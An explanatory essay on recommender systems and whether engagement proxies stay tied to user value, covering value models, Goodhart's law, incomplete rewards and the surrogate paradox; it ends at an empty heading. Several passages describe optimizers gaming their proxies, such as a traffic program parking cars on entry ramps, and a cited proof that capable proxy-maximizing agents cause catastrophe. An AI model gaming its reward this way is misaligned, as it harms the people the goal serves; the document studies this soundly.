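# Reward robustness in recommender systems: do engagement measures stay tied to the goals they stand for?

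## What does a recommender system optimize, and what is it meant to achieve?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a large collection to show a particular person, and ranks them. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube and arrange the rows of films on Netflix. Most people who open Facebook have more posts waiting than they could read in one sitting, so the ranking largely determines which posts they see.

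A recommender system sorts items by giving each one a score. Its builders might want the score to reflect how glad a person will be to have seen the item, but server logs don't record that, so platforms predict engagement, which the logs do record, and sort by the predictions. Engagement means the actions a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or time spent watching. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a platform optimizes or monitors in place of its goal. Engineers also call the optimized quantity a reward, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score.

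### One feed request, step by step

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed this common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes banned items. A model that needs little compute then cuts the remaining items, often millions, to about 500 candidates, and a model that needs more compute scores each candidate. Finally, the system reorders the list so that the top is not all one topic or one author.

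X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, and the May 2026 release shows how the software handles a request. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It gathers recent posts from those accounts and adds posts from the rest of the network that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, including liking it, replying, reposting, lingering on it, muting the author and reporting it. The software combines these estimates into one score per post, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user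 does not follow, and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it checks for deleted posts, spam and violence, displays the feed, and stores information about the request.

Facebook's feed has the same basic structure. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, a lightweight model selects roughly 500 posts, other models make predictions about them, and the system sorts them by a relevance score while keeping a mix of content types.

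The prediction models learn from past engagement, so what the user does next becomes training data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour produces data, data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see prompts new behaviour. The data therefore cover reactions only to posts that earlier versions of the system showed.

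### The value model

Thorburn and colleagues, like some platforms, use the name value model for the formula that turns the predictions into a score. At its core it is a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

A hypothetical feed has two posts that users can like or reply to, and it scores each post as 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply). Many users would like post A, but almost none would reply to it. Post B would get fewer likes and more replies.

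| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Post B ranks first when the reply weight is 10, and post A ranks first when it is 3. They tie at a weight of 5, where both score 0.25. The user, posts and predictions are the same in both columns.

The predictions and the weights should therefore be assessed separately. An engineer can check a prediction by collecting all the posts with a P(reply) of 0.04 and counting whether about four in a hundred viewers replied. A similar count cannot establish that a reply is worth ten likes, because that weight is either a judgement about value or a guess about what will serve some other objective later.

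Among the ways platforms set the weights, Thorburn and colleagues mention negative weights for actions that express disapproval, weights that differ from user to user, and weights that an algorithm picks to raise one overriding metric, such as retention (whether users come back). Platforms also have to keep the weights up to date. If a designer enlarges the like button, for example, more people press it and each like is less informative. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that engineers at Pinterest tune a weight for each action according to business need.

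Finding the weights that increase retention most is hard even for a platform with all the data. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people with experience at large platforms or in universities. It reports that experiments on weights must be so large and long that a team can try only a few combinations. It also reports that records of ordinary use give more precise but biased estimates, because users and sessions with many replies differ from others in other ways too. The participants knew of no agreed best practice.

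Newer architectures have kept the weighted sum. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces the usual cascade of models with a single model but still adds up its predictions with fixed weights. X has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking but still uses a weighted sum. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds* that these platforms first use a set of rules to assign a value to each kind of past behaviour. The relative value of likes and replies is then built into the training labels.

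Real value models are also much longer than the invented one. They include penalties for probable spam or clickbait, and Cunningham and colleagues say the extra terms and adjustments often number in the hundreds. A system's reward specification is the full statement of what it optimizes, including the signals, weights, constraints and time horizon.

### What a platform can measure

Besides engagement and retention, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four kinds of measurement. Quality metrics score an item on traits such as how informative or toxic it is, regardless of who sees it. In item-level surveys, a random sample of users answers a question about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" User-level surveys cover the experience of the platform as a whole. User controls are settings that let people block an account, mute a word or choose a chronological feed.

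Engagement includes different kinds of signals. Moehring and colleagues place them on four scales: from impulsive to deliberative, from effortless to onerous, from inferred to stated preference, and from ambiguous to clear. Resharing a link without opening it is impulsive and effortless. A long comment takes work and usually some thought, although they concede that people also write long comments when ranting. Comments are also ambiguous, because users comment on both what they like and what they dislike. The invented feed gives ten points to any reply, regardless of these differences.

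Platforms rely heavily on engagement partly because it is plentiful. Nearly every session produces some, whereas platforms show surveys on a small fraction of impressions and most controls are used by only a few percent of users. Engagement also arrives within seconds or minutes. Return visits take days or weeks, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes them as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Engagement is also personal, so P(reply) differs between two people looking at the same post, whereas a quality score is the same for everybody.

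Platforms also have organizational reasons to optimize for engagement. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay by Tom Cunningham, points out that predicting engagement is a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended and invites accusations of paternalism. Moehring and colleagues note that on platforms funded by advertising, more time and activity also mean more revenue.

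There is decent evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases how much people use a platform. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms at their workshop had kept such groups going for longer and also saw lower retention. But these experiments compared the chronological feed with the full production ranking, which included quality terms, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to predicted engagement alone. They also don't measure any effect on the people who write the posts.

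### Four meanings of "maximize"

A critic may say that a platform maximizes engagement, and the company may reply that it cares about long-term value. Both can be right if they are talking about different decisions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective.

| Level | What it decides | Time scale | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline | What the company or a team aims for | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, prevalence of content that breaks the rules |
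| Holdout | Whether a team's changes helped, compared with users who did not get them | 6 to 12 months | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch | Whether to release one change | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Value model | Which post ranks first | Each request | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Each level stands in for the one above it. In the invented feed, the system ranks B first because of its predicted replies. The company then uses a two-week test to choose between a reply weight of 10 and one of 3. Months later, it learns from a holdout whether the year's changes brought people back more often. It also reports its daily active users. *Ranking by engagement* argues that company leaders care mainly about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Teams still often get short-term engagement targets, mainly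 because engagement is easier to measure.

Launch tests are short. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million daily users, tested a new re-ranking model on 5% of its traffic for seven days, and *SWIM* (2026) reports gains of 0.351% in time spent in the app and 0.048% in seven-day retention. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, estimates that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, a seven-day test captures about 15% of it and a fourteen-day test about 28%.

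An effect that changes sign over time is a worse problem than a small effect that grows. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the ranking of a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active than others by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. Activity in the first month was thus a misleading proxy for long-run activity, and a poor basis for deciding whether to drop the quality terms. Predicted engagement was still useful in the value model, since ranking largely by it had retained users longer than a roughly chronological feed on the same platform.

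In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Netflix engineers Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) write that a new model often does better on past data but then shows flat or negative results with real members. They argue that the model has improved, and that the problem is usually the reward, which the better model maximizes more effectively but which does not fully match long-term satisfaction. Their remedy is to revise the reward and test again.

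### Which goal, and whose?

A count of daily active users is still a proxy for something. Meta gives Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they find valuable, in the long term as well as in the moment. Pan and colleagues want members to get lasting enjoyment, which also makes them likelier to keep paying. Behind such statements lie at least five different goals:

- momentary enjoyment, or how much the user likes the post while looking at it;
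- considered preference, or what the user would pick on reflection;
- long-run benefit to the user, for example in sleep, mood or knowledge, whether or not the user connects it with the feed;
- effects on other people, from the author who receives the replies to the quality of public debate;
- revenue for the company.

*Better Feeds* uses "long-term user value" to mean outcomes that fit a user's deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations, which is closest to the second goal. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) considers a broader range of things an evaluation might cover, including well-being, legal and human rights, and public safety.

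Suppose post B is a jab at a local politician, and a reader spends an hour writing a reply. The company sells more advertisements. The reader may have enjoyed the argument, may wish the next morning that they had gone to bed instead, and may have made the evening worse for everyone else in the thread. The system logs one reply and gives it the same weight whichever of these are true.

The goals also conflict with each other, sometimes in ways that complicate the case against engagement. *Ranking by engagement* distinguishes low-quality content such as clickbait, which draws clicks but typically hurts retention, from sensitive content such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Sensitive content often raises both engagement and retention, and users often say they want it. Platforms limit it anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers and regulators object. For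 sensitive content, engagement may be a fair proxy for what users say they want but a poor one for the effects on everyone else. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on which goal is meant and whose goal it is.

### Reward robustness

Reward robustness is the degree to which raising the proxy keeps advancing the goal across users, kinds of content, time and strength of optimization. Decoupling is the point at which raising the proxy stops advancing the goal or starts to set it back. Both are separate from predictive accuracy, since a model can estimate P(reply) accurately to two decimal places for a post that everyone who replied regrets having seen.

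Suppose the goal in the invented feed is what users would choose on reflection. Replies might track that goal for people who mostly write to friends but not for people who mostly argue with strangers, and for recipes but not for politics. They might also track it this year but stop once the app puts a reply box under every post. Stronger optimization can do damage even when users and posts stay the same, which makes it easy to overlook. A reply weight of 3 modestly favors conversation. At a weight of 100, post A scores 1.20 and post B 4.05, likes hardly count, and the feed puts the posts people are most likely to answer at the top, whatever their reason for answering.

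## What must hold for a proxy to stay tied to its goal?

A platform testing whether replies are a good proxy would probably start by checking whether users say they value the posts that get more replies. Even if they do, that correlation was measured on posts the feed showed under its old weights. Raising the weight on replies brings up different posts, and among those the correlation may be weaker or even negative.

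### Value plus bait

A small model shows how this can happen. Write a user's engagement with a post as E = V + B. V is the post's value to the user, which is the goal in this example. B, for bait, is everything else that draws engagement, such as a misleading headline or an insult. Zero stands for an average post on each scale, and V has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The platform sees only E. On average, each extra unit of E brings this much V:

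slope = (variance of V + covariance of V and B) ÷ (variance of V + variance of B + 2 × covariance of V and B)

If bait is independent of value, the covariance is zero. With a bait variance of 0.25, the slope is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, so engagement is a good guide. With a variance of 4, the slope falls to 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If the variance is still 4 but posts with more bait tend to be less valuable, with a correlation of -0.6, the covariance is -0.6 × 1 × 2 = -1.2 and the slope is -0.2 ÷ 2.6, or about -0.08. Selecting more strongly for E then lowers V, as the last two columns show for normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

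| Bait | Correlation of E and V | Slope | Average V, top 10% by E | Average V, top 1% by E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.25, independent | 0.89 | 0.8 | 1.57 | 2.38 |
| Variance 4, independent | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| Variance 4, correlation -0.6 with V | -0.12 | -0.08 | -0.22 | -0.33 |

A negative correlation between bait and value doesn't do this alone. With a bait variance of 0.25 and the same correlation of -0.6, the slope is about 1.08, because a post can hardly reach a high E without being good. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for normal distributions the goal keeps rising with the proxy as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy between them. It therefore matters whether the posts a feed chooses among differ more in value or in bait. Ten articles about the same football match, for example, probably differ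 more in the bait in their headlines than in value.

Whether a proxy stays tied to its goal also depends on how common extreme values are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal that ranges from 0 to 1 and an independent discrepancy with a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are fairly common. Selecting on the proxy raises the goal at first, but harder selection lowers it again until the selected items are no better than random ones, because the very highest scores are nearly all discrepancy. They suggest that selecting less than about half of the items can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9, as can selecting less than 14% when it is 0.99. A feed that shows 10 of 500 candidates selects 2%, and by the same formula it would need a correlation of 0.9998 to avoid this problem. The rule is far too strict for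 normal distributions, and if the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes a better guide among the highest-scoring items.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens and notes that they often occur together.

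Regressional Goodhart is the V + B model with independent bait. Selecting for a high E also selects for a high B, so the top posts are less valuable than their engagement suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact proxy. It is also the mildest form, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for it with Bayesian statistics, which here means multiplying E by the slope. Applying the same correction to every post leaves the ranking unchanged, but the correction helps when the platform knows that slopes differ between sources. For example, a post with an E of 3 from a publisher with a slope of 0.2 has an expected value of 0.6, so it should rank below a post with an E of 1 from a publisher with a slope of 0.8.

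In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Between 5 and 50 replies, more replies may mean a better conversation, but a post with 5,000 may be a pile-on. This happens either because the platform fitted too simple a curve to the ordinary range or because a different process produces replies at the extreme. The failure is hard to predict because ordinary data contain few posts with so many replies.

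Causal Goodhart arises when the platform does something that changes the proxy without changing the goal in the same way. If the app sends notifications urging people to reply, replies go up, but nobody values the posts more. A correlation due to a common cause can mislead in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. A feed that rewards long posts could likewise end up with longer posts that are no better.

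Something similar happened with real listeners in the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes. Participants heard songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by previous downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up, and people downloaded them more because they were near the top. A song's popularity differed widely between identical copies of the site, and its quality, measured in a control group, predicted its popularity poorly. The download counts partly reflected how the site had ranked the songs earlier.

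Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. For example, a creator who knows that the recommender counts replies may write "comment YES for the recipe". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which an agent exploits a metric for its own ends from "cobra effects", in which an incentive the regulator created prompts the behaviour. The term "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

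*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this division, arguing that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. In the regressional case, independent error makes top posts somewhat less good than they look, but a platform still gains by optimizing, whereas in the other three it can lose.

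### Rewards that leave something out

The proxies discussed so far contain something extra, but a proxy can also leave out part of its goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The machine increases its reward step by step until the reward can go no higher.

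It follows that if the process settles down, every attribute the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, since otherwise the machine could trade a little more of it for reward. It also follows that the loss outweighs the gain for any incomplete reward if two conditions hold: pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough to matter. Diminishing returns typically make the first condition true.

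Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The designer's goal is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows this example worked through from an invented starting point, with no attribute allowed below zero.

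| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete reward works well for a while. It decouples from the goal when it reaches 10, but nothing in the reward indicates this point. Most of the damage comes late, when the goal falls by almost 1.9 while the reward gains its last 0.14.

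Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in reward is a gain in the goal. That is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. The other is to keep updating the reward to include the attributes that currently add most to the goal per unit of resource. If the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement. In the table, revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to reward at the start. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally and the designer should stop. To know when that happens, the designer has to track well-being, which was left out because it was hard to measure.

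### A correlation that breaks under optimization

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe designers as picturing typical behaviour and choosing a proxy that correlates with the goal in that setting. Their formal definition therefore uses a base policy, or reference policy, which is how the system acts before anyone optimizes the proxy. For a feed, that could be the current ranking. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

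The definition permits the proxy and the goal to disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when cars drive normally. A program that optimized average speed parked its cars on the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, and everyone behind the parked cars waited indefinitely.

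The proposed remedy is to optimize the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound, with both improvements in standard deviations under the base policy:

improvement in goal ≥ (1/r) × (improvement in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies. It grows fast when the new policy makes rare combinations much more common. Suppose political arguments make up 10% of what a feed shows, and r is 0.8. If a new ranking raises their share to 20% and leaves the rest of the mix in the same proportions, √χ² is about 0.33, and the goal is guaranteed to improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.2 standard deviations. If their share rises to 50% instead, √χ² is 1.33, and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations for the same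 guarantee. With a smaller rise in the proxy, the goal may still improve, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The penalty covers the situations a policy leads to as well as the actions it takes, because small changes in each decision can add up. In a simulator of people with diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and slightly smaller doses led over time to dangerous blood sugar levels. The true reward, in thousands, was -72.6 under the base policy and -599 after optimizing the proxy without restraint (closer to zero is better). With the penalty it was -47.6, close to the -43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

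Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the method relies on one fixed proxy and that its guarantee is weak if that proxy is an unlucky choice. They instead optimize for the worst case among all true rewards that have the stated correlation with the proxy, and get better worst-case results in five test environments.

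None of the environments in either paper is a recommender system. A platform would also have to estimate r, which requires measuring the goal on a sample of posts. The bound is relative to the current feed, so if that feed is already bad for users, staying close to it does little to protect them.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have a related problem with surrogates, early measurements that stand in for slow outcomes. People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat were more likely to die of heart disease, so a drug that reduced these heartbeats looked promising and won approval. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that later trials found the drug increased cardiac deaths. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

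Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, explain how it could happen to a streaming service. A change might greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were going to stay anyway, and slightly reduce it among those likely to leave. With invented numbers, and with retention as the company's goal:

| Subscribers | Weekly hours, before → after | Retention, before → after |
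|---|---|---|
| Loyal half | 10 → 12 | 98% → 98% |
| Wavering half | 2 → 1.5 | 70% → 66% |
| All | 6 → 6.75 | 84% → 82% |

Average viewing rises by 12.5%, but retention falls by two points, even though people who watch more are more likely to stay both before and after the change. Viewing doesn't harm retention here either, since the wavering half leave more often because they watch less. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states more generally that even a positive average causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome can't rule out the surrogate paradox.

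*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by some route other than the surrogate. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome might go together only because of a common cause. The third is whether the treatment might move the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. The streaming example illustrates the third problem. Bibaut and colleagues also mention a common cause. Subscribers with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so the correlation overstates how much extra viewing would improve retention.

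*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes. Second, the treatment must not shift any part of the surrogate's distribution downwards. Third, at any given level of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. The streaming change fails the second condition, because the lightest viewers watch less. A platform could notice this in an ordinary short test by looking at the whole distribution of viewing instead of only the average. Checking the third condition means waiting for the retention data.

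### Items, users and product changes

"Engagement goes with value" can mean that posts with more engagement are more valuable, that users who engage more get more value, or that product changes that raise engagement also raise value. All three can be true, but none implies the others. A value model has to order posts for one person, so it relies on posts with more engagement being more valuable. A decision to launch a new ranking relies on product changes that raise engagement also raising value.

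In an example from *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), people who click more may buy more, but changes that make a page more like clickbait raise clicks and reduce purchases. The relation across users is also easy to confuse with the relation across changes in data. Across 96 comparisons at Netflix, the apparent slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% larger with one million users per experiment than with 15 million, because chance differences between users account for more of the apparent relation in smaller experiments.

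*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains why a surrogate that tracks the outcome across patients can fail to predict how a treatment affects that outcome. A drug's toxicity may increase with its effect on the surrogate and cancel the benefit. The analogy for a feed would be autoplay that keeps users watching for an extra hour when they would otherwise have slept.

The relation between a proxy and its goal across product changes can also hide differences between groups of users. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) simulated 30 experiments with data from a short-video app. Early clicks and the long-term outcome changed in the same direction in 97% of them. But within groups of more and less active users, early clicks changed in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect 68% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because the data covered only about 7,000 people. The long-term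 outcome was also itself based on watch time and retention.

### How well the theory fits a feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine increases its reward as far as possible. A feed is more constrained, because it can only choose among existing posts and a score built from probabilities has a ceiling. With weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, for example, the score can never exceed 11. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a flawed proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. It also proves "Goldilocks' law", which says that even with little information about the true reward, there is a proxy that improves on the present state if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The evidence that ranking largely by predicted engagement keeps more users than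 a roughly chronological feed is consistent with limited optimization of a proxy being helpful, at least when the goal is retention.

But the limit changes over time. A better prediction model selects harder even with the same weights. The Netflix engineers use this to explain why some new models do well on past data but perform worse than expected with members. Launch tests add another round of selection, because teams keep the changes that raised the metric and drop the rest. Over years, a platform may optimize much harder than any single ranking decision suggests.

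The assumption of scarcity fits fairly well, since a screen has few slots and users have limited time. But removing duplicate posts or fixing a slow page can improve engagement, diversity and well-being together, and the theorem's losses begin only when no such improvements are left.

The model's assumption of one person with fixed preferences fits recommender systems badly. A feed has users, authors and advertisers who want different things, and even one user may want different things at different moments. Exposure may also change what people like, and then it isn't obvious whether to judge the result by their old tastes or their new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple version in which a user has a fixed underlying preference, but their answers drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 recommendation algorithms, proxy and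 goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539. The simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems, as the two researchers acknowledge, but it does show that a proxy can correlate well with the goal across many algorithms even when the algorithm that scores best on the proxy does poorly on the goal.

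The theorem also assumes a fixed reward, whereas real platforms retune their weights. Retuning resembles the remedy of regular updates only if the changes address what the reward omits. Retuning to raise retention replaces one incomplete proxy with another.

So the theory doesn't predict that engagement must stop tracking value on a given platform. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably concludes that, in general, these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, but a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. For a feed, a survey of the posts users see today is only a partial substitute for such validation.

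### Four things that can move

A proxy that passes such a test can still fail later, because users, content, measurement or optimization strength changes. In the V + B model, starting from independent bait with a variance of 0.25 and a slope of 0.8:

| What moves | Example | New slope |
|---|---|---|
| Users | New users find the posts more alike in value, so the variance of V falls to 0.25 | 0.5 |
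| Content | Publishers write stronger bait, and its variance rises to 4 | 0.2 |
| Measurement | A redesigned button causes accidental taps, which add noise with a variance of 1 | 0.44 |
| Optimization strength | The feed shows the top 1% of posts instead of the top 10% | 0.8 if the relation is a straight line, unknown if it bends |

The platform observes only engagement, E, so it can't tell these changes apart. Accidental taps and extra bait, each with a variance of 1, have the same effect on the spread of E and on the slope, although a designer can fix the button that causes accidental taps in an afternoon.

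## Why do people engage with posts they say they do not want?

In the V + B model, bait draws engagement without adding value, but the model doesn't explain why people respond to bait. Platforms usually assume revealed preference, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user for whom this isn't true. They compare the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

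### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model splits the user in two. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If not, the reflective self, "system 2", decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes the impulsive self's habits into account. Four quantities describe the situation:

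- v, the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested;
- W, what the user would have gained by spending that time on something else;
- q, or span, the chance after each post that the reflective self still wants more;
- p, or moreishness, the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self.

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second phase the user gets nothing from the posts but keeps scrolling until one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases together gives

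session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Welfare here means the user's welfare as their reflective self judges it. If that welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its posts more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness, p | Posts the user wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Welfare |
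|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes session length but not welfare. It sees engagement nearly double, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes session length leaves the user with zero welfare, no better off than if the app didn't exist. In this example, that level is p = 10/11, and sessions last 20 posts.

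Session length could also have risen because the posts improved. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.947, sessions again last 19 posts, but the user's welfare is 19 instead of 1. An experiment that measured only session length would give the same result in both cases.

Moreishness isn't always harmful in this model, because posts that appeal to the impulsive self may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. Welfare then climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at a p of 0.68, and falls to zero at a p of 0.95. Session length rises throughout, from 10 posts to about 12 at a p of 0.68 and more than 29 at a p of 0.95, so the session data doesn't show where welfare starts to fall.

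This failure can happen even without greed. The platform in the model is meant to make its users happy, but it fails because its interpretation of their behaviour is wrong. A browser plug-in that a user installed to re-rank their own feed would have the same problem if it learned from their clicks.

The model depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a choice about values as much as psychology. Some people may underestimate how much an hour of silly videos benefits them. The model also assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them overall, and that the posts don't change during a session.

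*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes an experiment that recommended items to some people based on what they actually wanted and to others based on what they wished they wanted. It reports that the first group was more likely to choose the recommended items and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and was less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The last two findings are about intentions, though, and people often return to a service after saying they won't.

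### What it costs to retrain a feed

A user who understands this could try to steer the feed toward better posts by changing what they engage with. Shirali (2025) models what that would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes total engagement time and learns about each user from which items they engage with.

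Suppose a tempting post holds a user for ten minutes on average and a rewarding one for four. If she opens everything, the algorithm gets the most time from her by showing only tempting posts. If she still opens every rewarding post, showing those becomes the better choice only when she opens fewer than four in ten of the tempting ones, since 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Each time she skips a tempting post, she gives up something now, because tempting posts usually have some value too, and she benefits only later, through better recommendations.

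Retraining is therefore worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that there is a minimum horizon and calls it the "burden of alignment". Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards their own interests, while the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. The burden is greater when many other people really do prefer the tempting posts, because the algorithm then shows those by default and someone with different tastes has to work harder to stand out.

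A signal that takes a little effort and brings the user no direct benefit, such as an extra click on a button, can shorten the critical horizon considerably. It lets her express disinterest without giving up the post. This result is purely theoretical, and it assumes an algorithm that has already learned how each type of user behaves and that responds optimally. In practice, some people do seem to carry the burden of choosing their interactions strategically. The blogger Zvi, in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, complains that anyone who uses an algorithmic feed has to consider how every interaction will affect it as training data.

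### What Twitter users said about their feeds

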